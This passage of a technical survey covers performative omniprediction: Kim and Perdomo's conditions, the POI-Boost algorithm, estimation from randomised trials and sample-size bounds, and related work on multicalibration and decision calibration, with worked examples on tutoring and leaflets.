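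For an example of the opposite failure, suppose a district has two equally large groups of pupils and tutoring works equally well in both, but the model mixes the groups up.

| Group | True rate, untutored | True rate, tutored | Model, untutored | Model, tutored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Suppose the benchmark class contains two rules, tutoring everyone and tutoring nobody. The model correctly predicts average graduation rates of 0.8 and 0.6 for them. It also predicts that tutoring raises the graduation rate from 0.4 to 0.9 in group A and lowers it from 0.8 to 0.7 in group B, which is the same size. A district that wants pupils to graduate and has free tutors will therefore tutor only group A. The district expects 85% of pupils to graduate, but only 70% do, compared with the 80% who would have graduated if everyone had been tutored.

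Errors of this kind are to be expected, because someone who picks the decision with the best predicted result will tend to choose decisions whose results the model overstates, much as the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who overestimated the prize. The condition on the model's own rules reveals the problem, with a gap of 0.15. A check on the benchmark rules can't, because the rule that picks the best predicted result isn't one of them.

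Both conditions adapt earlier ones from ordinary prediction. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) calls the earlier conditions hypothesis outcome indistinguishability, for the benchmark rules, and decision outcome indistinguishability, for the predictor's own rule. It shows that together they imply loss outcome indistinguishability, which compares the loss of a benchmark rule with the loss of the predictor's own rule on the same outcome. Under outcome performativity, the two rules may lead to different outcomes for the same person, so there is no shared outcome on which to compare them. The performative versions instead check each rule against the outcomes it brings about.

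### Why the two conditions are enough

Theorem 2.7 in Kim and Perdomo's paper states that a response model satisfying both conditions with tolerance ε is a performative omnipredictor with tolerance 2ε. For any loss ℓ in L and any benchmark rule h in H,

PR_ℓ(h̃_ℓ) ≤ SR_ℓ(h̃_ℓ) + ε ≤ SR_ℓ(h) + ε ≤ PR_ℓ(h) + 2ε.

The three inequalities have different sources:

1. The real risk of the user's rule is at most ε above its simulated risk, by the condition on the model's own rules.
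2. The user's rule has the lowest possible simulated risk, because the user chose the best decision under the model for each person separately. No benchmark rule can beat it there.
3. The simulated risk of the benchmark rule is at most ε above its real risk, by the condition on benchmark rules.

The second inequality holds by construction, without any assumption about the world, so only the other two can fail. The proof does not require p* to be smooth in the decision, the performative risk to be convex, or the loss to reward accuracy. The loss can be any bounded function of y, the decision and the person's features.

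We can check the chain of inequalities on the district with the muddled groups. Its rule has a real loss of 0.3 and a simulated loss of 0.15, and tutoring everyone has a loss of 0.2 in both the simulation and reality. The chain becomes 0.3 ≤ 0.15 + 0.15 ≤ 0.2 + 0.15 ≤ 0.2 + 0.15. If we count only the model's actual error, the theorem allows a shortfall of up to 0.15 against the benchmark. The real shortfall is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1.

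The factor of 2 can't be removed. Suppose all pupils are alike, one program gives a graduation rate of 0.5 and another gives 0.7, and the model predicts 0.6 for both. Each estimate is off by 0.1. If the district breaks the tie by choosing the worse program, its graduation rate is 0.2 lower than it could have been, twice the error in each estimate.

### Optimal compared with what

"Optimal" in this theorem means no worse than the best rule in H, up to 2ε. This can be a low bar if H contains only weak rules. For example, if H contains only the two rules that send every voter the same leaflet, then even the flat model, which always predicts 0.5, is a performative omnipredictor for both campaigns with zero error, because every rule under comparison gets 50%. Adding the rule ŷ = x to H raises the "yes" campaign's shortfall to 0.3.

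The guarantee is also only a lower bound on how well the rule a user computes will perform. That rule need not belong to H, and it may be much better than anything in H. With a model that includes the interaction term, the "yes" campaign would win 80% of the vote even if H contained only the two constant rules, although the theorem would not guarantee that result.

At the other extreme, one could put every possible rule into H. The condition on benchmark rules then becomes very strict, even for a single steering loss. Let e(x, ŷ) = p*(x, ŷ) − p̃(x, ŷ) be the model's error. One of the rules in H picks, for each person, the decision with the largest error, and another picks the decision with the smallest. Under the loss 1 − y, the condition says that the average error is at most ε for the one rule and at least −ε for the other. Subtracting,

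E[max e(x, ŷ) − min e(x, ŷ)] ≤ 2ε, with the maximum and minimum over decisions.

So the model's estimate of the difference between any two decisions is off by at most 2ε, averaged over people. The probabilities themselves can still be wrong. Suppose every pupil's true probabilities are 0.6 under one decision and 0.8 under the other, but the model returns 0.5 and 0.7 for half of the pupils and 0.7 and 0.9 for the rest. Under both decisions, its predictions are 0.1 too low for the first half and 0.1 too high for the second, so the errors cancel on average under any decision rule. The model has the baseline wrong for every pupil but still leads to the right decisions for anyone with this loss.

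With detailed features, almost every pupil is unique, so no realistic amount of data could show that a condition holds for all rules. In practice, H has to be a restricted class, such as decision trees of limited depth or the rules a district might plausibly write into a manual. Choosing H means judging which alternatives a user would regret not having used.

Choosing the collection L requires a similar judgment, because a user whose loss is outside L has no guarantee. Losses may depend on x, so L can include one that counts only dropouts from a particular neighborhood. This protects users who care about a group that has little effect on the overall average.

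Losses that depend on x also allow a model from one population to be used in another. Kim and Perdomo list this property, "universal adaptability", among the consequences of their approach; earlier work had established it for ordinary prediction. Suppose a second district has the same Nature but a different mix of pupils, and let w(x) be the share of pupils with features x there divided by their share in the first district. The average loss in the second district equals the average of w(x)ℓ(x, ŷ, y) in the first. Multiplying a loss by a non-negative weight doesn't change which decision is best for a given pupil, so the second district can use the same rule, and the theorem covers it as long as L contains the weighted loss. If L doesn't contain it, errors that cancelled in the first district's average may not cancel in the second's. In the table above, the model's average for tutoring everyone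 was correct at 0.8. In a district where group A makes up 80% of pupils, the model would give 0.86, but the true rate would still be 0.8.

### A small model of a complicated world

Whether a pupil graduates may depend on friends, health, a parent's job and a great deal else, and no manageable formula for p* need exist. Kim and Perdomo prove that a performative omnipredictor of manageable size exists anyway. They measure size by circuits, computations broken down into elementary logical steps. If circuits of size s can compute the losses in L and the rules in H, then for any Nature there is a performative omnipredictor of size

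poly(s, number of decisions)/ε²,

where "poly" stands for some polynomial. The bound grows with the complexity of the losses and rules, with the number of options and with the precision. The complexity of p* doesn't appear in it, and neither does the number of losses or rules.

A counting argument shows how this is possible. A model that returns 0.5 everywhere is at a distance of at most 0.25 from Nature, where distance is the average of (p* − p̃)² over people and all k decisions, equally weighted. Whenever the model violates one of the two conditions by more than ε for some rule and some loss, we can adjust its values at the decisions that rule takes, in the direction that reduces the violation. For losses between 0 and 1, an adjustment of the right size reduces the distance by at least ε²/k. The distance can't fall below zero, so both conditions hold after at most k/(4ε²) adjustments. With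 two decisions and a tolerance of 0.1, the limit is 50 adjustments.

Each adjustment adds to the model a piece about as complex as one loss and one rule, so the model's complexity depends on s. Nature affects that complexity only through the starting distance, which is 0.25 however complicated p* is. In the referendum, an upward adjustment of 0.3 for the rule ŷ = x and a downward adjustment of 0.3 for ŷ = −x turn the flat model into the correct one.

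For a tolerance of 0.01 the count rises to 5,000, so whether it is small depends on the tolerance. The theorem also doesn't specify how to find the adjustments. Someone has to notice that the flat model is wrong about ŷ = x, and they couldn't learn this from records in which every voter got the same leaflet. Learning a response model therefore requires data on every decision, preferably from a randomized trial.

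### Optimal decisions and stable forecasts

The proof of Theorem 2.7 has the same three steps as the proof that calibrated forecasts are performatively stable. Both replace real outcomes with simulated ones, compare rules on the simulated outcomes, and then return to real outcomes. They reach different conclusions because they simulate outcomes differently. In the stability proof, the simulated outcome equals 1 with probability p, the announced forecast, regardless of the rival rule's decision. In Kim and Perdomo's proof, it equals 1 with probability p̃(x, h(x)), which changes with the rival's decision. Perdomo makes this comparison himself and concludes that Kim and Perdomo's conditions give optimality and his own give stability.

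In the referendum, suppose the "yes" campaign has always sent everybody the leaflet about student fees. A forecast based on age gives 0.8 for younger voters and 0.2 for older ones, and it is exactly right. It passes every test function of features and forecast, and it is stable against every rival under squared loss. Older voters look like a lost cause to the campaign's strategists. Yet 80% of them would support the measure if they got the leaflet about pensions, and sending it to them would raise the "yes" vote from 50% to 80%.

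If the campaign switched leaflets for older voters, it would have to learn a new forecast, but a correct response model would still be correct.

Stability, however, does not require anyone to list the possible decisions in advance or try all of them on people. Kim and Perdomo's guarantee requires both, and a hospital may have good reason to refuse such a trial.

*From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) draws the same contrast for forecasters who learn round by round. Its algorithms achieve an online form of stability even when predictions affect the features as well as the outcomes, which goes beyond outcome performativity. It leaves online performative omniprediction, which would give a guarantee for many losses at once, to future work.

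## Training the response model on randomised data

The argument that a small response model exists relies on the assumption that someone can find and correct the model's errors. Kim and Perdomo's algorithm, POI-Boost, does this using data from a randomised trial. POI stands for performative outcome indistinguishability, and boosting means building a predictor out of many small corrections.

### Auditing and correcting

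For each person, the model stores k probabilities, one for each of the k available decisions. Kim and Perdomo write this number as |Ŷ|. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Set every probability to 0.5.
2. Search for a loss ℓ in L and a rule h for which the model's expected loss and the real expected loss differ by at least ε. The rule can come from the benchmark class H, or it can be the rule that a user with loss ℓ would compute from the current model.
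3. If the search finds such a pair, correct the probabilities of the decisions that h takes, and go back to step 2.
4. If it finds none, stop.

Step 2 is called auditing. When the algorithm stops, the model meets the indistinguishability conditions for both the benchmark rules and its own rules, so it is a performative omnipredictor with tolerance 2ε.

To write the correction down, let err be the modelled loss minus the real loss, SR_ℓ(h) − PR_ℓ(h), and let

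d(x) = ℓ(x, h(x), 1) − ℓ(x, h(x), 0),

which is how much more the user loses if the outcome is 1. For each person, the probability p̃(x, h(x)) becomes

p̃(x, h(x)) − η · d(x), with η = ε · sign(err)/ℓmax²,

where ℓmax is the largest possible loss. Results below 0 or above 1 become 0 or 1, and the probabilities of the other decisions stay the same. Under the steering loss 1 − y, for example, d(x) is −1. If the model makes the loss of a rule look too high, err is positive and the rule's success probabilities go up by ε.

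### Why the corrections come to an end

The proof tracks the squared distance between the model and Nature, added up over decisions and averaged over people:

Φ = E[Σ (p̃(x, ŷ) − p*(x, ŷ))²].

Expected loss is linear in the probability of the outcome, so err is the average of d(x) times the model's error at h(x). Expanding the square shows that a correction changes Φ by at most

−2η · err + η² · E[d(x)²] ≤ −2ε|err|/ℓmax² + ε²/ℓmax² ≤ −ε²/ℓmax².

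The last inequality holds because the search returns only gaps of at least ε. Moving a probability back into the range from 0 to 1 can only bring it closer to Nature's. Since Φ starts at k or less and can't fall below zero, the algorithm makes at most kℓmax²/ε² corrections. The limit given earlier for losses up to 1, k/(4ε²), is smaller because Φ starts at k/4 or less when every probability starts at 0.5.

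The paper's algorithm box uses a different step, η = −ε · sign(err)/ℓmax, which doesn't fit this proof. The minus sign moves the model away from Nature, and the scale is wrong unless ℓmax is 1. With ℓmax = 2 and the sign corrected, a gap of exactly ε would give no guaranteed progress.

### Six corrections in the referendum

In the referendum example, a voter supports the measure with probability 0.5 + 0.3xŷ, where x is the age group and ŷ is the leaflet. L contains the losses of the two campaigns, and H contains the rules ŷ = x (send the matching leaflet) and ŷ = −x (send the other one). The algorithm runs as follows with ε = 0.1.

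| Correction | Rule | Model before | Nature | Model after | Φ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ŷ = x | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.13 |
| 2 | ŷ = x | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.10 |
| 3 | ŷ = x | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.09 |
| 4 | ŷ = −x | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 5 | ŷ = −x | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| 6 | ŷ = −x | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The model equals Nature after six corrections, while the paper's bound is 200. The bound is loose partly because Φ starts at 0.18 instead of 2, and partly because it assumes that each correction reduces Φ by only the minimum of 0.01, whereas the first reduces it by 0.05. With the minus sign printed in the paper, the first correction would have lowered the model from 0.5 to 0.4, and later ones would have lowered it to 0, where the search would keep finding the same error forever.

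The match is exact only because 0.3 is a multiple of the step. If the leaflets shifted support by 0.25, the algorithm would stop after four corrections with every probability off by 0.05. If they shifted it by 0.05, the algorithm would make no corrections, since no gap reaches 0.1. The flat model would pass, and neither campaign would learn which leaflet to send. The tolerance has to be smaller than the effects users care about, and a smaller tolerance requires more data.

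### Keeping the model small

A careless implementation of POI-Boost would produce a model too large to use. Suppose a correction concerns a rule that a user computes from the current model. Applying the correction to a patient requires working out which decision the rule selects, which takes the current model's probability for every decision. If the code calls the current model once for each of the k decisions, and that model was built the same way, the number of calls is multiplied by k at each correction. With two decisions, 20 such corrections lead to about a million calls, and 50 lead to about 10¹⁵.

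Kim and Perdomo keep the model from doubling in size with each correction by having it return all k probabilities at once, as a vector. One call to the old model then gives everything needed to find the rule's decision and correct the vector. The model starts with a vector of 0.5s and applies each correction once, in order. Each correction adds a fixed amount of work, so the model's size grows in proportion to the number of corrections. The theorem on small omnipredictors depends on this, because a bound on the number of corrections would not guarantee a small model if each one doubled its size.

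### One trial for every rule

The search compares each rule's modelled loss with its real loss. The modelled loss is easy to compute from people's features and the model. The real loss depends on outcomes under the rule, so measuring it directly would mean putting the rule into practice and waiting for the outcomes, which is infeasible for a million candidate rules.

A randomised trial can stand in for all of those deployments. The district gives each pupil one of the k decisions at random, with equal chances, and records the features, the decision and the outcome. Any rule h agrees with the random decision for about one pupil in k. Those pupils experienced what h would have given them, and because chance selected them they are representative. Therefore

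PR_ℓ(h) = k · E[ℓ(x, ŷ, y) · 1{h(x) = ŷ}],

where the average is over the trial and the indicator 1{h(x) = ŷ} is 1 if the rule agrees with the random decision and 0 if not. The factor k makes up for the pupils who drop out of the sum. Statisticians call the method inverse propensity weighting, because it divides each record by the probability of the decision that the person received.

For example, suppose a trial sends leaflets to 400 voters and gets these results:

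| Voters | Fees leaflet | Pensions leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| Younger | 80 of 100 support | 20 of 100 support |
| Older | 20 of 100 support | 80 of 100 support |

The trial's data let us estimate the "yes" campaign's loss under two rules that the trial didn't follow. For ŷ = x, we use the younger voters who got the fees leaflet and the older voters who got the pensions leaflet. Of these 200 people, 40 don't support the measure, so the estimate is 2 × 40/400 = 0.2. For the rule that sends everyone the fees leaflet, we use the left-hand column, where 100 voters don't support the measure, so the estimate is 2 × 100/400 = 0.5.

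The chances of treatment need not be equal as long as they are known and none of them is zero. If a trial tutors each pupil with probability 0.2, a tutored pupil's record counts five times and an untutored pupil's 1.25 times. The review *Statistical Methods to Adjust for Treatment Switching in Real‐World Clinical Studies* lists the second requirement as positivity, meaning that people with any combination of characteristics must have some chance of getting the treatment. Without a trial, researchers have to estimate the chances, often with logistic regression, according to *Enhancing causal inference in population-based neuroimaging data in children and adolescents*. A trial avoids errors from this estimation because the chances are known.

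Chance can still distort the estimate. If the random decisions happened to agree with the rule for 210 voters instead of 200, multiplying by 2 would overstate the loss. Dividing by the actual number of matches would be better. *Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation* develops refinements of this kind and reports consistent improvements in simulations, including when the estimates are used to choose a rule from data.

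### How many people the trial needs

The same records can evaluate many rules because the chance that any one of many estimates is badly wrong grows slowly with their number. According to Kim and Perdomo, all |H||L| estimates are within ε of the truth, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the trial has

n ≥ 2ℓmax²k² · log(2|H||L|/δ)/ε²

people. For two decisions, a million rules, ten losses between 0 and 1, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this is about 63,400. A billion rules would need about 85,500. Deploying each rule separately would take on the order of |H|/ε² people, which is 400 million for a million rules, even before a logarithmic factor that pushes it into the billions. Hoeffding's inequality, which the proof uses, gives a requirement four times smaller than the printed one, or about 15,800 people.

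These numbers cover one check of the rules in H. The full algorithm needs many more people because it also has to check the rules that users compute from the model, and those change after each correction. Each round needs new outcomes, since the model has already been fitted to the old ones and its rules will look better on them than they really are. The rules in H don't depend on the model, so their real losses need measuring only once.

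The total in Proposition 4.5 of the paper is of order

k²ℓmax² log(|H||L|/δ)/ε² + k³ℓmax⁴ log(k|L|ℓmax/(δε))/ε⁴.

The second term accounts for the changing rules and is usually the larger one. With the figures above and the constants of the single check, each round needs about 40,600 people, so the limit of 800 rounds brings the total to about 32 million. The total grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, so halving ε multiplies it by about 16. Starting Φ at k/4 and using Hoeffding's inequality at full strength would reduce the total to about 1.8 million. But reliably telling a gap of ε from noise requires estimates finer than ε, which raises the total again by a constant factor. Kim and Perdomo say they weren't aiming for the tightest bounds.

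To compute the modelled losses, the algorithm also needs feature-only records for tens of millions of people. These are easy to collect because nobody has to assign those people a decision or wait for an outcome. The random decisions don't depend on the model, so a district can run one large trial and split the records into batches for the 800 rounds, rather than run 800 successive trials.

If the ten losses are known, a trial of 63,400 people is enough to find a near-optimal rule for each one. The trial estimates every rule's loss to within ε under all ten, so the rule in H with the lowest estimated loss is within 2ε of the best rule in H. POI-Boost gives the same guarantee but uses 500 times as much data.

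The extra data make it possible to train a single model that users can apply on their own. Someone who picks rules directly from the trial needs the records, a learning algorithm and the skill to use it, and must repeat the process for each new loss. With an omnipredictor, a user needs only the model and a loss. Kim and Perdomo describe this as moving the technical burden from the user to the designer. An omnipredictor is most useful when many users can't get the data, such as patients who each weigh side effects differently. For a single school district with one goal, picking a rule directly makes more sense.

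### Finding an error without trying every rule

A trial of 63,400 people has enough data to check a million rules, but a computer still has to find the rule with a large gap. It can try a million rules one by one, but not all decision trees of depth five on 20 features. Kim and Perdomo turn the search into a standard problem, cost-sensitive classification. Each example consists of a person's features and a cost for each possible decision, and the learner looks for a rule with a low average cost.

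Each example uses a loss ℓ, a record (x, ŷ, y) from the trial, and a simulated outcome ỹ drawn from the model's probability p̃(x, ŷ). The decision ŷ has cost ℓ(x, ŷ, ỹ) − ℓ(x, ŷ, y), and every other decision has cost zero. By inverse propensity weighting, k times the average cost of a rule is its modelled loss minus its real loss. If a rule's average cost is very negative, the model underestimates its loss. Running the learner again with the signs of the costs reversed finds rules whose loss the model overestimates.

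In the referendum example, the starting point is the flat model and the loss is the "yes" campaign's, 1 − y. With the signs reversed, the cost of a leaflet is ỹ − y. Among younger voters, this averages 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 for the fees leaflet and +0.3 for the pensions leaflet. For older voters the two values are swapped. The rule with the lowest average cost therefore sends everybody the matching leaflet. Half the records agree with this rule, so its average cost over all records is −0.15. Doubling the size of this average gives the gap of 0.3 that led to the first correction in the table above.

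The learner finds this rule without a formula for p*. The logistic regression on the same data failed because its formula lacked the term xŷ. Here the class H must contain a good rule, which is a weaker requirement than specifying how voters respond.

If some rule has an average cost of −ρ or less, the learner only needs to return one with an average cost of −ρ/2 or less. Each round of the search runs the learner twice per loss, so ten losses over 800 rounds take up to 16,000 runs. Checking the users' own rules needs no learner, because there is only one such rule per loss. Cost-sensitive classification is hard in the worst case, but ready-made software works well in practice.

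If the learner is efficient, the running time of POI-Boost grows polynomially with log|H| and roughly in proportion to |L|, so it can handle a huge number of rules but only a moderate number of losses. However, the number of losses can overstate the computation needed. For example, suppose each district's loss is 1 − y plus its own cost κ for each tutored pupil. For any fixed rule, κ adds the same amount to the modelled and the real loss, so it cancels in the gap between them, and one search of H covers every value of κ. Only the check on the districts' own rules depends on κ.

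### Populations with a different mix

A model trained on one district's pupils also works for a second district if L contains the loss reweighted by w(x), the share of pupils with features x in the second district divided by their share in the first. Universal adaptability extends this to a class W of such weights. If the model satisfies both indistinguishability conditions for each loss in L multiplied by each weight in W, it is a performative omnipredictor for every population that W describes. It then automatically works for any mixture of those populations.

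*Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea for statistical estimates, such as an average in a population for which the analyst has no outcomes. The usual method, propensity scoring, estimates w(x) by comparing people in the two populations, which requires a sample from the new population at training time (*HappyMap*, 2023). A predictor that is multicalibrated for a class of candidate weights needs no such sample, and its estimates are about as accurate as those from the best weights in the class. *HappyMap* extends the multicalibration approach from estimating averages to prediction and statements of uncertainty. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) gives conditions under which calibration also partly carries over to the new population.

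POI-Boost can do this without changes. For the model that mixes up two groups of pupils, in the district where group A makes up 80% of them, the weights are 1.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Under the weighted steering loss, the model predicts a loss of 0.14 for tutoring everyone, but the real loss is 0.2. This gap of 0.06 exceeds ε = 0.05, so the search finds it. The correction lowers the prediction for group A by 0.031 and for group B by 0.008. The change for B is in the wrong direction, because the model already understated B's rate with tutoring. Overall, though, the model moves closer to Nature, and further rounds can correct the prediction for B.

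The amount of extra data needed depends on how different the populations are. The number of losses becomes |L||W|, and the largest loss becomes ℓmax times the largest weight. Suppose a group makes up 2% of pupils in the trial and 20% in the new district. Its weight is 10, so a single check needs a hundred times as many people, more than 6 million instead of 63,400, and the leading term for the whole algorithm rises ten-thousandfold. The method cannot cover a population that includes people of a kind absent from the trial.

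The guarantee covers changes in the mix of pupils that are unrelated to the model. It doesn't cover changes in how a given pupil responds, as when the new district's tutors are worse, or families who move or change their behavior because of the model. Something has to stay constant for a trial in one place to inform decisions in another, and Kim and Perdomo say it isn't obvious what would stay constant if decisions affected both features and outcomes.

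### Many decisions, and other people's decisions

These sample sizes are for a short list of decisions. The number of people needed is proportional to k² for a single check and to k³ for the full algorithm, where k is the number of decisions. If the decision is a published forecast in steps of 0.01, there are 101 options, so one check would take about 160 million people and the whole algorithm trillions. The trial would also require absurd announcements, such as telling pupils with excellent records that they had a 3% chance of graduating. Trials are much better suited to choices such as whether to tutor a pupil than to choosing among many possible forecasts.

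The method also requires yes-or-no outcomes. Kim and Perdomo say it could handle larger sets of outcomes, but that the extension is technical, and they don't carry it out.

A more basic limit is the assumption that one person's decision doesn't affect another's outcome. Where that fails, as in the car navigation example from Kehrenberg and colleagues, randomising doesn't help. If an app sends a random half of drivers down a side road, it measures how long the road takes with half the traffic. Inverse propensity weighting would then give that time as the estimate for a rule that sends everyone there. Tutoring has the same problem when tutors are scarce, since a trial that tutors half the pupils measures tutoring at half the caseload of a programme for everyone.

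### The people in the trial

Kim and Perdomo don't discuss whether it is right to assign decisions at random, and in some settings it plainly isn't. In the hospital where 40% of treated patients and 90% of untreated ones die, a trial with 63,400 patients would leave half untreated, and about 15,850 of those would die who would have lived with treatment. No ethics committee would allow this. Even if one did, such a large effect would be obvious within the first hundred patients, and the trial would stop.

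Stopping a trial early is right for the patients, but it leaves the response model short of data. A hundred patients can be enough to show that a treatment works on average but too few to show which rare kinds of patient it harms, which is something one would want a response model to predict.

The case for randomising is stronger when nobody knows which decision is better, or when there are too few resources for everyone. If a district has tutors for only half its pupils, a lottery doesn't reduce the total amount of tutoring, though it does take tutors from the pupils who seem to need them most. The district could instead randomise only a little, for example by giving each pupil the decision it would normally make 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. Fewer pupils then get a decision the district thinks is wrong. But the rarer records have to be weighted by ten instead of two,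 which raises the number of records needed for a single check by a factor of 25, to about 1.6 million. Protecting participants this way therefore means either making others wait for a larger trial or accepting less accuracy.

### Later algorithms

Researchers have since relaxed several of these limits, though mostly for ordinary prediction, where the decision doesn't affect the outcome.

*From Fairness to Infinity* removes the search with its Any Kernel algorithm, a randomised relative of K29. The algorithm handles infinite classes of rules without calling a separate learner, provided that a kernel captures both the rules and the losses, and it allows losses that weight people by their features. For an arbitrary finite class, the total error over T rounds is of order √(T|H|), so reaching an average error of 0.05 against a million unrelated rules could take about 400 million rounds. POI-Boost's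 bound is far better in that case because of its logarithm. Once outcomes respond to decisions, Any Kernel guarantees only a form of stability, so it doesn't replace a trial.

In ordinary prediction, the dependence on the number of losses is avoidable. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) shows that a relaxed form of calibration, called proper calibration, ensures that a predictor is right about its users' own decisions for every bounded loss at once. Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, prove that multicalibration is strictly harder to achieve than omniprediction, so any boosting method that goes through multicalibration uses more data than necessary. The main alternative sets the learner against an adversary that picks the worst loss, and yields a complicated, randomised predictor. Gibbs and Tibshirani give a more direct algorithm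 that produces a deterministic predictor. POI-Boost audits its two conditions instead of full multicalibration, so their lower bound doesn't apply to it directly, but the bound suggests that the fourth power of 1/ε may not be necessary.

*Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (2025) allows outcomes with several numerical components and users with any set of actions. The amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of components for general losses that change gradually, but the bounds are better for some utility functions from economics. *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (2026) keeps to yes-or-no outcomes and extends omniprediction to a wider class of losses for forecasters who learn round by round.

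Treating the decision in a trial record as one more feature is not enough to extend any of these methods to outcome performativity. The resulting forecasts would be good on average for decisions chosen at random, but users choose the decision with the best predicted result, which the model tends to overstate. A user's best action also depends on the forecasts for all k decisions together, whereas in ordinary prediction it depends on a single forecast, so calibrating that forecast is enough.

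## How much multicalibration a response model needs

POI-Boost uses a list of losses fixed in advance. In ordinary prediction, a developer doesn't need this list, because a sufficiently calibrated forecast works for a whole family of losses not specified beforehand. Part of this method carries over easily to response models, but another part becomes very demanding.

### One forecast for all convex losses

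Omniprediction began with *Omnipredictors*, by Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021). In one of their examples, the same estimate of a person's risk of infectious disease may decide whether she can go for a walk and whether she can work in a nursing home, where a mistake does far more harm. The usual practice is to train a separate model for each loss function, a measure of how bad each mistake is. *Omnipredictors* proves that one multicalibrated forecast can replace all these models if every loss is convex and Lipschitz, meaning that its graph against the user's action is bowl-shaped and no steeper than some slope B.

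Their version of multicalibration sorts people into cells. Everyone in a cell gets the same forecast p, which equals the cell's outcome rate. For each benchmark rule c, the absolute value of the covariance between c(x) and y inside a cell, averaged over the cells, must be at most α. Because p is the cell's outcome rate, this covariance equals the cell's average of c(x)(y − p), the usual multicalibration error. According to *Oracle Efficient Online Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2023), earlier round-by-round algorithms controlled a maximum error instead of this kind of average, and controlling the maximum gives weaker results for omniprediction.

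The theorem says that a user who takes the best action for each forecast has an expected loss at most 2αB above that of any benchmark rule. (Losses such as the exponential, which are Lipschitz only on part of their range, add a small extra term.) The proof looks at one cell and changes the benchmark rule step by step:

1. Replace the actions of the people with y = 1 by their average action, and do the same for the people with y = 0. Because the loss is convex, this can't raise the expected loss.
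2. The small covariance means that these two averages are nearly equal. Replace both by the average action of the whole cell. Over all cells, this costs at most 2αB.
3. The benchmark now takes a single action for the whole cell. The user also takes a single action there, and hers is the best one, because the forecast is the cell's true rate.

Step 1 fails without convexity, and Gopalan and colleagues give an example where the theorem fails as well. Take three features, each a fair coin toss worth 0 or 1, and let y = 1 when their sum is even. No weighted sum of the features is correlated with y, so a forecast of 0.5 for everyone is perfectly multicalibrated for weighted sums. A user who guesses y from this forecast is wrong half the time, while the rule "guess 1 if at least two features are 1" is wrong only a quarter of the time. That rule is a weighted sum with a cut-off, and a loss that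 contains a cut-off isn't convex.

### Calibration plus multiaccuracy

A forecast p is multiaccurate for a class of functions c(x) if the average of c(x)(y − p) is close to zero for every c in the class. Multiaccuracy is weaker than multicalibration because these functions depend only on the features. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* shows that ordinary calibration plus multiaccuracy for the right class gives omniprediction for any bounded losses, convex or not.

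The argument uses one quantity, ∂ℓ(t) = ℓ(1, t) − ℓ(0, t), which is how much more a user loses from action t when the outcome is 1. Replacing simulated outcomes by real ones changes the expected loss by

E[∂ℓ(t)(y − p)].

If t is a benchmark rule's action c(x), then ∂ℓ(t) depends only on the features, and the expression is a multiaccuracy error. If t is the user's own action, then ∂ℓ(t) depends only on p, and the expression is a calibration error. When both errors are small, omniprediction follows by the same three steps as in the proof of Theorem 2.7, which Kim and Perdomo modelled on this one.

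In the example with three coin tosses, the user loses 1 for a wrong guess, so ∂ℓ is −1 when the rule guesses 1 and +1 when it guesses 0. For the rule with the cut-off, the average of ∂ℓ(c(x))(y − 0.5) is −0.25. The flat forecast fails this test by 0.25, which is the gap between the rule's simulated loss of 0.5 and its real loss of 0.25.

The drawback is that the tests now depend on the losses, and the functions ∂ℓ(c(x)) may be much harder to search than the rules. This problem disappears for rules with yes-or-no answers, because ∂ℓ(c(x)) then takes only two values and is a linear combination of c(x) and a constant. Multiaccuracy for the rules plus calibration therefore covers every bounded loss. The problem also disappears for the losses used in linear and logistic regression, for which ∂ℓ(t) = −t.

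When it applies, this route needs far fewer calls to the learning algorithm that looks for errors than full multicalibration does. The best known bounds are of order 1/σ² for calibration plus multiaccuracy and 1/(α²σ⁴) for full multicalibration, where σ is the correlation the learner is guaranteed to find. With α and σ both at 0.1, that is about 100 calls instead of a million, ignoring constants. However, Gibbs and Tibshirani found a tension between calibration and multiaccuracy and proved a lower bound on the difficulty of achieving both at once.

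### As fine as the users' decisions

*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) proves that if forecasts are calibrated, no way of turning them into actions beats treating them as true probabilities. It also measures miscalibration by the payoff a user loses by trusting the forecasts.

Many users don't need forecasts to be right at every value. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) introduced decision calibration, which requires only that each user in a chosen set can use the forecasts to correctly compute the average loss of any decision rule that users in the set would follow. The forecaster picks the set and tells users what it covers. The guarantee applies to averages over the population, not to any single decision.

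Suppose a rain forecast is 0.5 on half of all days and 0.9 on the others. It rains on 40% of the 0.5 days and on all of the 0.9 days, so the forecast isn't calibrated. Ann considers carrying an umbrella 0.45 times as bad as getting wet, so she carries one whenever the forecast is above 0.45, which is every day. The average forecast is 0.7 and it rains on 70% of days, so the forecast is decision calibrated for Ann alone.

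Another user, Bob, puts the nuisance at 0.6 and carries an umbrella only when the forecast is 0.9. On the days he leaves it at home, the forecast is 0.5 but it rains only 40% of the time, so decision calibration fails for the pair. If Ann copied Bob's rule, her average loss would fall from 0.45 to 0.425, although according to the forecasts it would rise to 0.475. Decision calibration for both users would rule out this gain, since it ensures that no user does better by switching to another's rule.

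### What the tests can see

Multiaccuracy and multicalibration correspond to two levels of outcome indistinguishability, an idea Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2021. They ranked the levels by how much access a test has to the forecasts. Multiaccuracy corresponds to the lowest level, "no-access", where a test receives a person's features and an outcome, which may be real or simulated. Multicalibration corresponds to the "sample-access" level, where the test also receives that person's forecast. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) defines ordinary calibration using tests that receive the forecast and the outcome but not the features.

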